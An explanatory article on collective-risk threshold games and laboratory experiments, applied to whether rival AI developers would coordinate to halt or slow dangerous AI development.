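# Collective-risk experiments with catastrophic thresholds and what they suggest about halting dangerous AI

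## The decision to halt a dangerous AI and the games used to study it

A collective-risk experiment is a laboratory game in which members of a small group each receive some money and decide, round by round, how much to give up to prevent a shared disaster. Everyone keeps what is left if the group's payments reach a set total, but may lose it otherwise. Researchers devised the game in 2008 to study climate change and have since run it with different levels of danger, unequal players, elected representatives and, recently, language models. It also bears on the newer question of whether companies or governments that share a danger from artificial intelligence would stop in time.

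Several firms, in more than one country, build AI systems that could harm all of them. The main worry in 2026 was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better successor, which then designs a better one, perhaps faster than people can follow. In late July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. According to the full text, which thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, every company and every country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), called this "the classic prisoner's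 dilemma". Whether that is right depends on how large the danger is and on whether a second dangerous system adds to it.

Halting can mean switching off an AI system that is already running, or stopping the work that would make it more capable. The 2026 debate was mostly about development, and often about measures milder than a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed slowing the improvement of AI models, but added that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. In the example that follows, "running" covers both operating a dangerous system and continuing to develop it.

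### Two rivals and one danger

In a simple model, two developers must each choose whether to halt or run, and neither can bind the other. If both halt, each gets 100, in money or whatever else they value. If only one runs, it gets 160 and the other gets 70, because customers, staff and influence move to the one that runs. If both run, neither gains on the other and each gets 100 again. But running causes a catastrophe with probability p, which leaves both with zero. Each developer wants to maximize its own average payoff.

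A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. We can find one by holding the rival's choice fixed and working out which reply gives the higher payoff.

Suppose first that the danger is the same whether one developer runs or both do. If the rival halts, halting yields 100 and running yields 160 × (1 − p), so running yields more when p is below 37.5%. If the rival runs, the danger exists whether or not the developer halts, so halting yields 70 × (1 − p) and running yields 100 × (1 − p). Running then yields more unless p is 100%.

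Below 37.5%, each player does better by running, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to run. Each then gets 100 × (1 − p), though each would have got 100 if both had halted. The game is a prisoner's dilemma because each player's best choice leads to an outcome that is worse for both. A promise to halt would help little, since each side would gain by breaking it even if it trusted the other completely.

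When p is above 37.5%, the game becomes an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Each developer wants to halt only if the other does, so both halting and both running are equilibria. Nobody needs to force the developers to halt, but each needs to be confident enough that the other will. The confidence required falls as p rises. At a risk of 40%, halting does better on average than running only if the probability that the rival will halt is above 82%. At a risk of 50% the figure drops to 43%, and at 80% it is about 8%.

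If each running system instead carries its own independent risk p of causing a catastrophe, a developer whose rival halts still does better by running only if p is below 37.5%. If both run, the chance that neither system causes a catastrophe is (1 − p)². Against a running rival, halting therefore yields 70 × (1 − p) and running yields 100 × (1 − p)². Running yields more only if 1 − p is above 0.7, which means p must be below 30%.

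Below 30%, the developers are in a prisoner's dilemma again. Between 30% and 37.5%, they are playing chicken, a game in which each prefers to halt if the other runs and to run if the other halts. It has two equilibria in which one player runs and the other halts. Each would rather be the runner, so each has a reason to look committed early. Above 37.5%, halting is best whatever the rival does.

The table gives the average payoffs at three levels of risk. Both halting is always worth 100 each.

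| Risk p | Running alone | Halting alone | Both run, same risk | Both run, separate risks | Game if the risk is the same | Game if the risks are separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 128 | 56 | 80 | 64 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 35% | 104 | 45.5 | 65 | 42.25 | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
| 50% | 80 | 35 | 50 | 25 | Assurance game | Halting always better |

AI probably falls somewhere between these two assumptions. Rival systems may share the same flaws, so that a second one adds little danger, or they may fail in different ways. If the second system adds an independent risk half the size of the first, the game is never chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when the first system's risk is below 37.5% and an assurance game between 37.5% and 60%, while above 60% halting is always better. With these payoffs, the game can be chicken only if the second system adds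 more than four fifths of the risk of the first.

In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) analyses a closely related game. Two parties each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, which brings a benefit of 1 to the party that starts it and expected damage of r to each party. If two such processes do twice the damage of one, the game is a prisoner's dilemma at r = 3/4, and at r = 3/2 a party does worse by starting one, whatever the other does. If two processes are no more dangerous than one, r = 3/2 gives an assurance game.

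Conitzer illustrates the assurance game with two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. A tenant living there alone would never light a candle. But if the other tenant lights candles anyway, going without doesn't protect the house, since one flame is enough to burn it down. It is odd that the tenants would end up in the equilibrium where both light candles. Conitzer's best guess is that they got used to tiny, harmless candles and kept up the habit when the shops had only large ones. Similarly, AI developers got used to everyone pushing ahead when the systems were weaker. This example of the assurance game seems better than the usual one of two hunters, because it explains why people might expect the worse equilibrium.

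In Conitzer's game at r = 1/4, both parties are better off if both go ahead than if neither does. The halting example leaves out this possibility because it assumes that a joint run brings no benefit over a joint halt, so any risk makes the joint run worse. Somebody who expects AI to cure diseases would reject that assumption. If a joint run were worth 120 to each developer instead of 100, and the risk were the same for one runner or two, both developers would prefer it to a joint halt as long as p stayed below about 17%. Game theorists call this situation, in which neither side wants to cooperate or regrets not cooperating, deadlock. The payoffs of a single round in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) have this order, and only the risk that builds up over the whole race turns them into a dilemma.

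Much of the disagreement over which game describes the AI race is about numbers like these. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma and finds that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, is a trust dilemma. In their view, an AI powerful enough to be worth racing for is also powerful enough to provoke a war or escape its makers' control, so states that put survival first should prefer mutual restraint. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship as chicken and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Sorting by subject can mislead, because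 all three games appear in the halting example even though its subject stays the same.

The rivals may also disagree about which game they are in. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, point out that states act on the danger they perceive. Suppose that one developer puts p at 20% and the other at 50%, and that each knows the other's view. If the risk is the same whether one or both run, the optimist runs whatever the pessimist does. The pessimist expects this and runs too, despite believing that a catastrophe is as likely as not. If the risks are separate, the pessimist halts but the optimist still runs.

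The assumption of a fixed p is open to objection. Amodei rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster, and holds that the risk depends on how carefully people build the systems. He is surely right to some degree, but greater care does not always leave the rivals better off. Suppose again that the risk is the same whether one developer runs or both do, and that safety research cuts it from 40% to 20%. At 40%, the developers could have settled on halting together, for 100 each. At 20%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and both run, for an average of 80 each. If they would have run at 40% anyway, the research raises their average from 60 to 80.

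### The standard collective-risk game

The two-player games have too few players to represent the real decision. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, quotes Anthropic as writing that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to agree. The two-player games also reduce the decision to a single choice, whereas real rivals watch one another for months or years and can change course. The collective-risk game has more players, and they choose repeatedly over several rounds.

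*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* restates the original rules. Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. Players choose privately but see everyone's contributions after each round. If the fund reaches the threshold of €120 by the end, each player keeps whatever they did not contribute, and the experimenters spend the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If the fund falls short, a lottery decides whether the players lose everything they kept. In the original experiment, the probability of this catastrophe was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the group.

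*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) defines the payoff in terms of x, a player's total contribution, and X, the whole group's total. If X is at least 120, the player takes home 40 − x. If X is below 120, the player takes home nothing with probability p, and 40 − x otherwise. Contributions are not refunded. A group that stops at €118 therefore has the same probability of losing everything as a group that gave nothing, and its members have less left to save.

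The fair share is €20 per player, or €2 a round, which divides the threshold equally and takes half of each player's endowment. Players can make up for others who give less, within limits. If one gives nothing, the other five must average €24, and if three give nothing, the other three must give their entire endowments. Six people giving the maximum contribute €24 a round, so a group with an empty fund can still reach the threshold after five rounds but not after six.

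Later experiments changed these rules by adding uncertainty, early warnings or pledges. Under threshold uncertainty, players know only the range in which the threshold lies. Under impact uncertainty, they know the threshold but not how much they would lose by missing it. An early-warning signal is information that arrives during play and narrows or moves the range for the threshold. A pledge is a non-binding announcement of what a player will contribute.

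Most elements of the game have a fairly plain counterpart in a decision to halt AI, but the threshold's counterpart is less obvious. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two competing AI firms and treats the threshold as a level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with. That level rises steadily, and once the leading firm's systems exceed it, the firms risk a disaster that would permanently end both their profits. On this reading, rivals contribute by holding capability back, and they reach the game's threshold if together they hold back enough.

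| Element | In the standard game | In a decision to halt AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Six people | Firms or states that build or run dangerous AI |
| Endowment | €40 each | The income, influence and security that each has at stake |
| Contribution | €0, €2 or €4 a round | Gains that a developer gives up by switching off a system or stopping work on it |
| Threshold | €120 in the fund | Enough restraint, across all developers, to keep the danger in check |
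| Fair share | €20 each | An equal division of the restraint needed |
| Rounds | Ten, with a known end | The time left before the danger becomes irreversible, which nobody knows |
| Visible contributions | Everyone sees every payment | Inspectors or disclosures that show who has halted |
| No refunds | The money is gone even if the group fails | Lost time and revenue, which a developer cannot recover if others carry on |
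| Catastrophe probability | 10%, 50% or 90%, announced in advance | The chance that unrestrained AI causes a disaster, on which experts disagree |
| Lottery over savings | All players lose what they kept, or none does | A disaster that also strikes those who held back |

The games are an imperfect match for the decision to halt a dangerous AI. A developer that halts may give its rivals the lead, whereas a player who pays into the fund does not make the others richer. Players can also pay extra to make up for someone who gives too little, but halting AI may be a weakest-link problem, in which the least careful developer alone determines how safe everyone is.

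## What theory predicts when a group must reach a threshold to avoid disaster

Each player in the standard game wants the fund to reach €120 but wants the others to pay for it. Huynh and colleagues prove that, when the catastrophe probability p is below 100%, the game has only two kinds of Nash equilibrium. Either nobody contributes anything, or the fund ends at exactly €120 and no player has given more than p times the €40 endowment. From this we can work out how likely the disaster must be before self-interested players would pay to prevent it.

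### A threshold that everyone knows

If the fund ends below €120, anyone who contributed would have done better to give nothing. The group would have failed anyway, and the player would have entered the lottery with the full €40. A failing group is therefore in equilibrium only if nobody gave. If the fund ends above €120, the excess is at least €2, because contributions come in steps of €2. Somebody could have kept that €2, and the group would still have reached its target.

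Suppose the players' contributions total exactly €120, the amount needed to avoid disaster. If any player gives less, the whole group fails, so a player who is going to give less may as well give nothing. A player who gives €x keeps €(40 − x) for certain. A player who gives nothing loses the €40 with probability p, and so keeps €40 × (1 − p) on average. Giving €x is at least as good as giving nothing if x is no more than 40p.

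Six players will therefore pay at most 240p in total, which covers the €120 only if p is at least 50%. At a risk of 10%, nobody would give more than €4, so six players would raise at most €24. At exactly 50%, each player's limit is €20, so the group reaches €120 only if everyone gives €20. At 90%, the limit is €36, which allows some very unfair equilibria, such as four players giving €30 each while the other two give nothing. The four end up with €10 each and the two with €40 each, but none of the four would gain by giving nothing, since that would leave them with €4 on average.

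The 50% figure comes from the experimenters' choice of a threshold equal to half of the group's money. In general, the minimum probability is the threshold divided by the total endowment. The less AI developers must give up to pause, the lower the risk at which joint restraint can be an equilibrium. If they could remove the danger by giving up a tenth of everything they have at stake, a risk of only 10% could be enough.

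Everyone giving nothing remains an equilibrium even at a risk of 99%, because one player can add at most €40, a third of the threshold, and so gains nothing by contributing alone. At a risk of 90%, players who all give nothing are left with €4 each on average, but they would each have €20 if they all paid their fair shares.

When the risk is above 50%, the game is much like the assurance game between two developers, and confidence that the others will give matters again. Suppose each player gives either €20 or nothing. Giving is the better choice if the probability that all five others will give is above (1 − p)/p, which is 67% at a risk of 60%, and 11% at a risk of 90%. If the five decide independently, each must be about 92% likely to give to meet the first threshold, and about 64% likely to meet even the second.

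When the risk is below 50%, there is no dilemma, because the group does best when nobody pays. Giving the fair share leaves €20, and keeping everything leaves more than €20 on average. This is the deadlock case from the two-developer example. A group that fails to reach the threshold at a risk of 10% has therefore made no mistake. Groups that paid deserve some criticism, because they would have kept more on average by paying nothing.

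Huynh and colleagues prove that the ten-round game has the same equilibrium totals as a game with a single decision, even though players can watch each other and threaten to stop paying. A player who gives nothing throughout gets at least 40 × (1 − p) whatever the others do, so no threat can make anyone pay more than 40p in equilibrium. The proof leaves open whether players would follow their plans after an unexpected move, because a Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that nobody would want to carry out when the time came.

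### A threshold that nobody knows

The standard game never becomes a prisoner's dilemma, but a similar game does when players are unsure where the threshold lies. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, model ten players who buy chips for a common project. Each player can buy ten chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought returns €0.05 to each player. If the group buys fewer chips than the threshold, each player loses €15.

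The cheap chips stand for ordinary cuts in emissions, and the expensive ones for technology that removes carbon dioxide from the air. The €0.05 represents each country's benefit from slower warming. A cheap chip brings the group €0.50 but returns its buyer only half its cost, so without the threshold the players would face an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. An expensive chip costs more than it brings the whole group, unless it helps prevent the catastrophe.

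Suppose first that everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, or 15 per player. A player who buys ten cheap chips and five expensive ones pays €6. Each player starts with €11 to spend and receives €7.50 from the group's 150 chips, so this player finishes with €12.50. A player who bought nothing while the other nine bought 15 each would save €6 but cause the catastrophe and finish with €2.75. If nobody buys anything, each player ends €4 in debt, which the experimenters cover from a separate fund of €20. As in the standard game, both buying enough and buying nothing are equilibria.

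Now suppose that the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200, with every value equally likely, so the average is still 150. Within that range, one more chip lowers the probability of catastrophe by one percentage point. One per cent of €15 is €0.15, and the usual return adds €0.05, so an expensive chip is worth €0.20 to its buyer but costs €1. All ten players benefit equally, so the chip is worth €2.00 to the group, which is more than it costs.

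With a narrower range, each chip removes more of the risk:

| Possible thresholds | Width of range | Risk removed by one more chip | Value to the buyer | Value to the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 1 percentage point | €0.20 | €2.00 |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 3.3 points | €0.55 | €5.50 |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 5 points | €0.80 | €8.00 |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 10 points | €1.55 | €15.50 |

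An expensive chip repays its buyer only in the last row. If the range is w chips wide, a chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which covers the €1 price when w is at most 15/0.95, or about 15.8. In general, a chip repays its buyer when the range is no wider than the loss from the catastrophe divided by the chip's net cost, meaning its price minus the buyer's own return. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, derived this dividing line and tested it on students, whose behaviour differed sharply on either side of it.

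Beyond the line, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is for all ten players to buy nothing and suffer the catastrophe, though they would all be better off if the group bought enough chips to be safe. An expensive chip costs its buyer more than it returns, whatever the others do, so nobody buys one. The cheap chips alone bring the group to 100 at most, which is too few to reduce the risk even when the range starts at 100. Each cheap chip then returns €0.05 to a buyer who pays €0.10, so nobody buys those either. Inside the line, the players still have to coordinate, because buying nothing is an equilibrium there too.

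Uncertainty about the threshold does so much harm, even when the average threshold and the loss stay the same, because no single chip is then likely to decide the outcome. When players know that the threshold is 150, the last chip saves each of them €15. A wide range of possible thresholds spreads this benefit thinly over many chips, but each buyer still pays the full price of a chip, and nine tenths of its benefit goes to other people.

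When the catastrophe is worse, the game remains a coordination problem under greater uncertainty about the threshold. If each player stood to lose €150, the range of possible thresholds could be about 158 chips wide before the game became a prisoner's dilemma. With AI, people disagree widely about how much restraint would be enough, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma, but the possible loss is enormous, which suggests a coordination problem. Without figures for both, we can't tell from the model which it is. A company's own stake may also be much smaller than the world's. If a catastrophe would kill millions of people but a company counts only its own lost profits, the formula should use the lost profits.

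### Why an uncertain loss makes no difference

In theory, impact uncertainty has no such effect. Suppose everyone knows the threshold is 150 chips, but the loss from a catastrophe could be anything from €10 to €20. A player who maximizes average earnings considers only the average loss, which is still €15. The prediction holds even if players disagree about the average, because with a known threshold, paying one's share beats buying nothing whenever the loss is above €5.25. A player who thinks a catastrophe would take €10 therefore has the same reason to pay as one who thinks it would take €20.

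Uncertainty about the loss doesn't help the group avoid disaster either when the threshold is very uncertain. If the threshold lies between 100 and 200, even a loss of €20 makes a chip worth only €0.25 to its buyer. The size of the loss would matter close to the dividing line. With a range of 20 chips, an expensive chip would be worth €1.05 to players who learned that the loss was €20, just enough to justify buying it.

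Players in the standard game know the threshold but not whether missing it will hurt them, which is a kind of impact uncertainty. If they think the probability of harm, p, is equally likely to be 80% or 100%, they should act as if it were 90%.

Knowing the threshold isn't always enough. If the loss in the chip game were between €2.50 and €5.25, the group would gain by reaching 150 chips, but each player would prefer to buy none. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, reaches a similar conclusion about treaties. When avoiding the catastrophe brings large net benefits and countries know the threshold, a treaty can easily coordinate them. When the net benefits are smaller, treaties typically achieve only modest cuts. Uncertainty about the threshold usually makes coordination collapse, and it makes little difference whether extreme values are very or only fairly improbable.

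If this is right, much of the public argument about AI risk concerns the less important unknown, how bad a catastrophe would be. Once rivals agree that it would be far worse for them than restraint, further evidence about its severity should change little, whereas evidence about how much restraint would prevent it could change their incentives.

### What happens when players copy the more successful

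Equilibrium analysis shows where a group could settle, but not which equilibrium it will reach. Santos and Pacheco (2011) study this question with a model of imitation in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy of the commons*. Players from a large population meet in random groups, and each either contributes a fixed share of the endowment or gives nothing. If a group has too few contributors, its members lose their money with probability p. Afterwards, players tend to copy those who earned more.

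Members of one group face the same fund and the same lottery, so whoever gave less always has the higher average payoff. Contributors can do better than free riders across the population, and so be imitated, only because their contributions sometimes decide whether a group succeeds. In the model, contributing raises a player's expected payoff when the chance of deciding the outcome, multiplied by p, is greater than the share of the endowment given up.

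In a group of six that needs three contributors, each giving 10% of their endowment, a player's contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold only if exactly two of the other five contribute. When a fraction x of the population contributes, the chance of this is 10x²(1 − x)³, which peaks at about 35% when x is 40%. If p, the chance of disaster when a group misses the threshold, is below about 29%, contributing always lowers a player's expected payoff, and contributors die out whatever their initial share of the population.

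At higher risks, the outcome depends on how many people contribute at the beginning. With p at 50%, contributors disappear if they start below about 20% of the population, and otherwise settle at about 63%. If failure always brings disaster, the tipping point falls to about 12% and contributors settle at about 74%. Contributors never take over completely, because once most people contribute, most groups have more contributors than they need, and people do better by free riding again. At that point the game resembles chicken, whereas it resembles an assurance game when contributors are rare.

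Larger groups do worse because each player is less likely to make the difference. That chance is at most 44% in groups of four that need two contributors, and at most about 12% in groups of 48 that need 24. Santos and Pacheco conclude that many small agreements may protect the climate better than a world summit. But in their model, a disaster strikes only the group that failed. If one careless developer could cause an AI catastrophe that reached everyone, a successful agreement among four others would not protect them. Having few leading developers is still an advantage, since each is more likely to make a difference.

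Chance also helps cooperation in the model. In a population of 50, where players sometimes make mistakes or try something new, chance can push the population past the tipping point. When the risk is high, the population then spends most of its time with contributors in the majority, even if it began with none. This is perhaps the most hopeful result in the theory, but it is hard to apply to AI. Players in the model live through many disasters and copy whoever did well, and people could not learn this way if the first AI catastrophe were irreversible.

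When the game has several rounds, players must also decide when to contribute. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) simulates players who can base their contributions on the total so far. Those who steadily gave their fair share soon lost out to players who gave nothing in the first half of the game and made up for it in the second. At high risk, groups of these late contributors reached the threshold more than 80% of the time. A slow start therefore need not mean failure, though it leaves little room for error. When early contributions earned enough interest, players gave mostly in the first half. AI developers might likewise act sooner if early restraint were worth more, for example because it gave safety researchers time to work.

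### Recent models of uncertainty

In evolutionary models, too, an uncertain threshold makes cooperation harder. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Fernández Domingos, Ichinose and colleagues, 2026) models groups of eight that need some number of contributors, where contributing costs 10% of the endowment. If that number is equally likely to be anything from zero to eight, one player's contribution has a one in nine chance of making the difference, whatever the others do, so contributing is worthwhile only if p is above 90%. If everyone knows that the group needs four contributors, the formula from Santos and Pacheco gives a minimum p of about 34%, though there must also be enough contributors to get past the tipping point.

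The players in this model can also pay to learn the threshold. When this costs a tenth as much as contributing, groups succeed more often at nearly every level of risk. When it costs as much as contributing, groups do worse than if nobody could buy the information. Sharing the information within the group lets cooperation start at lower risks. Those who buy it earn less than those who use it for free when the risk is too low for cooperation to take hold, and more when the risk is higher. This suggests that while the risk is low, rivals may free-ride on each other's research into how much restraint AI requires, and so do too little of it.

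Whether uncertainty about p is harmful depends on how people respond to what they learn. In *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty*, Zhou, Han and colleagues (2026) let p vary at random between 0 and 100% and add players who pay to learn its value and contribute only when it exceeds the level they tolerate. These players spread most easily when learning the risk costs little and they tolerate risks up to about 50%, but they raise cooperation only when they tolerate much less than that. If they wait for a risk of 60% or 80% before acting, cooperation falls below that of a population that never checks. So measuring the danger of an AI system is useful only if developers are prepared to act when the measured risk is still fairly low.

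These models draw the risk from a fixed distribution, but in reality cooperation may change the risk. In *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (2026), the risk, the cost of cooperating and the number of cooperators all affect one another. Cooperation can then persist at low risk and very low cost. But the population can always end up with universal free riding, maximum risk and maximum cost, and whether it avoids this depends partly on how many cooperate at the start. This model is closer to an AI race, where delaying a halt could make it more urgent and more expensive.

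### Assumptions behind the predictions

The calculations assume that players are risk-neutral, caring only about average earnings. Many people would rather have a certain €20 than a gamble worth slightly more on average, and they might pay at risks below 50%. Economists measure this caution with a coefficient that is zero for a risk-neutral person and higher for a more cautious one. Huynh and colleagues calculate that a player needs a coefficient of at least 0.85 to prefer paying the fair share at a risk of 10%. Such a player would choose a certain €20 over a 90% chance of €40, which seems extremely cautious for such small sums. Caution is easier to understand when a company's survival or people's lives are at stake.

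The players also start with equal endowments. If endowments differ, each player would pay at most p times their own, so at a risk of 60%, a player with €60 would pay up to €36 and one with €20 up to €12. The minimum risk stays at 50% as long as the group's total wealth is €240. But a very rich player can remove the bad equilibrium. At a risk of 90%, a player with €150 would rather pay the whole €120 alone than face the lottery. A dominant AI company could not prevent disaster alone if its rivals' systems were dangerous too, because it cannot halt on their behalf.

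Finally, a player who holds out gets no prize like the one for running alone in the two-developer example. Suppose a player who held out while the other five paid their fair share gained an extra €20, which a catastrophe would also destroy. Holding out would then be worth €60 × (1 − p) on average, and everyone paying the fair share would be an equilibrium only if the risk were at least 67%.

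## Experiments on how likely the disaster is

In theory, self-interested players in the standard game pay nothing when the disaster is less than 50% likely, and above that they pay only if they trust the others enough. Manfred Milinski and four colleagues ran the first test in 2008, with 30 groups of six students. The chance of disaster was 90% for ten groups, 50% for another ten and 10% for the rest. Groups paid more when the risk was higher, but even at 90% only half the groups reached the €120 threshold.

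| Catastrophe probability | Groups that reached €120 | Mean total paid | Left per player if nobody pays | Left per player if all pay €20 | Left per player, given what groups paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €118.2 | €4 | €20 | about €11 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €92.2 | €20 | €20 | about €13 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €73.0 | €36 | €20 | about €25 |

The last three columns are averages over the lottery. At a risk of 10%, players would have done best by keeping everything, yet they gave about €12 each. This was far too little to prevent the disaster, and according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a failing group's money did not go to climate protection either. Some students may have hoped to pay for the climate advertisement, and others may not have worked out the averages. The players at 10% ended up with about €11 less each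 than the best they could have done, a slightly larger loss than at 90%.

When the chance of disaster was 50%, paying €120 and paying nothing had the same expected payoff for a group, but the nine groups that failed paid about €89 each.

Only the groups at 90% had a clear reason to pay. The others may have cooperated less because they had nothing to gain by it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for the common view that a group will cooperate once it is convinced that the danger is great. Milinski and his colleagues drew a similar lesson, according to Luo, de Boer and colleagues (2025) in *Cooperative climate action under background risk*. They suggested that one way to solve the dilemma is to stress that paying too little will probably lead to large losses.

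Ten groups per risk level is also a small sample. If the risk made no difference, six successes among 20 groups would still split five to one or more unevenly between the two risk levels about one time in seven. The mean totals are better evidence because they reflect how much every group paid.

### Near misses

When the risk was 90%, players typically gave their fair share in the first round. Some then gave less, which everyone could see, and the fund fell behind the €12 a round it needed. Others later paid extra to make up the shortfall, but in half of the groups they paid too little or too late. The failing groups paid €112.8 on average, so a typical one would have reached the target if four more of its 60 decisions had each added €2.

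These groups paid nearly enough to prevent the loss, but still had only a 10% chance of keeping their remaining money. Each member had about €21 left, for an expected payoff of €2.12. If nobody had paid anything, the expected payoff would have been €4 each.

In *Avoiding disastrous climate change is possible but not inevitable*, Barrett (2011) argues that players can each act rationally and still be foolish as a group, because each wants to contribute only if enough of the others will. When contributions are not refunded, it is reasonable to wait and see what the others do.

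But waiting creates a new problem in the last round. Suppose the group still needs €8 and each player has €20 left. Any of them would gladly pay €4 if that ensured that the group reached its target, but they all choose at once, and each may hope that two others will pay. The game now resembles chicken rather than the assurance game it was at the start.

Abou Chakra and Traulsen found in simulations that the maximum payment per round determines when players start to contribute, because they wait for as long as they can still catch up. AI developers who believe they could halt at short notice have a similar reason to wait.

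### When every contribution reduces the risk

In an experiment published in 2017, Milinski and two colleagues relaxed the standard game's all-or-nothing rule. They tested 33 groups of six students from Kiel and Hamburg. Every group played ten rounds, faced a 90% risk if it paid nothing and could remove the risk by paying €120. For 11 groups, the risk stayed at 90% until the fund reached €120. For another 11, it stayed at 90% up to €80 and then fell steadily to zero. For the last 11, it fell steadily from the first euro. All players knew how the risk would fall.

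| How the risk falls | Mean total paid | Groups that reached €120 | Average risk at the end | Average earnings per player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, at €120 | €119.8 | 7 of 11 | 33% | €12.4 |
| Steadily, from €80 to €120 | €111.6 | 1 of 11 | 19% | €17.4 |
| Steadily, from €0 to €120 | about €87 | 0 of 11 | 24% | €16.8 |

Groups paid less when partial efforts counted, but they were safer on average and took home more. The four groups that failed under the all-or-nothing rule narrowly missed the threshold, and all lost their money. Bad luck also lowered earnings in the bottom row, where four of the 11 groups lost everything when about three would be expected. With average luck, players in that row would have earned about €19.

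These results don't justify telling people that the danger is gradual. The researchers suggest that the three rules can also represent what people believe about the danger, and those beliefs may be wrong. If the real threshold were sharp, a group that stopped at €111.6 because it believed the risk was gradual would still face a 90% risk. Only one of the 22 groups with a gradual risk paid enough to be safe under a sharp threshold.

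Self-interest can't explain how much the players gave when the risk started falling with the first euro given. A €2 payment lowered the risk by 1.5 percentage points, which was worth less than €0.40 to a player with €25 left. Players who cared only about their own average earnings would end up giving about €4 each, or €24 in total. The actual players gave more than three times that total, but less than the €113 that would have been best for the group.

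The sharp threshold also led generous players to give more, but it hardly changed what free riders gave. Players who gave less than their fair share fell short of it by about €15 per group under the all-or-nothing rule, and by about €16 when the risk began to fall at €80. Players who gave at least their fair share exceeded it by about €15 per group under the all-or-nothing rule, but by only half as much under the other. The extra giving is enough in a game where one player can pay for another. But if halting AI is a weakest-link problem, a warning that persuades only the careful developers will achieve very little.

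### A risk of 60% against a risk of 90%

Comparing two risks above 50% is a better test of whether greater danger brings more cooperation, because the group has good reason to contribute in both cases. Szekely, Lipari and colleagues (2021), in *Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms*, did this online with 286 people in Spain, about half of them students. On each of 28 days, participants joined a new group of six, received 100 points and decided once how much to give. A group needed 300 points, so the fair share was 50. The probability of catastrophe was 90% on half of the days and 60% on the other half.

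Groups reached the threshold 75% of the time at the higher risk and 48% of the time at the lower one. Average giving differed much less, at 52.2 points per player compared with 48.0. Because the threshold lay between these two averages, a small change in giving made a large change in the number of disasters.

The payoffs help to explain why people held back when the chance of disaster was 60%. Groups succeeded 48% of the time, so someone who always gave 50 points would have kept about 34 points a day on average, while someone who gave nothing would have kept at least 40. At 90%, groups succeeded 75% of the time, so someone who gave 50 would have kept about 39, while giving nothing guaranteed an average of only 10. People who distrusted their groups therefore had good reason to give nothing at 60%, even though everyone would have been better off if all had contributed.

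Szekely and colleagues also asked participants what they would give in different circumstances, and paid them according to their answers. Participants said they would give 34 points on average if most of the others gave less than 50 and thought that less was enough, and 52 if most gave at least 50 and thought that everyone should. This 18-point difference is about four times the difference in giving between the two risk levels. The comparison is rough because it is between answers about imagined groups and real daily decisions, but it suggests that convincing rivals that the others will hold back may do more than convincing them that the danger is even worse than they thought.

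In June 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the same team repeated the experiment with 293 new people (Vriens, Szekely and colleagues, 2024, *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*). They had expected the pandemic to make people more cooperative, but the overall success rate was almost the same, at 63% against 62%. The order in which people faced the two risks mattered more than the pandemic. The table shows how often groups reached the threshold.

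| Stage of the experiment | 2018 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% risk, first 14 days | 49% | 62% |
| 90% risk, after 14 days at 60% | 67% | 81% |
| 90% risk, first 14 days | 82% | 78% |
| 60% risk, after 14 days at 90% | 47% | 31% |

In both years, groups did better at a 90% risk than at 60%, whichever came first. But the results differed when the risk fell. In 2018, people went on giving more for a while, and Szekely and colleagues concluded that strong social norms had made cooperation persist. In 2020, giving dropped at once to 45 points, below the 50 points given by people who had spent two weeks at a 60% risk. Vriens and colleagues speculate that the pandemic had taught people to relax whenever a risk declined.

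If the 2020 result is the better guide, partial progress on AI safety could be dangerous. Developers who had held back when the risk was very high might stop holding back once it fell, even though the remaining risk still justified restraint.

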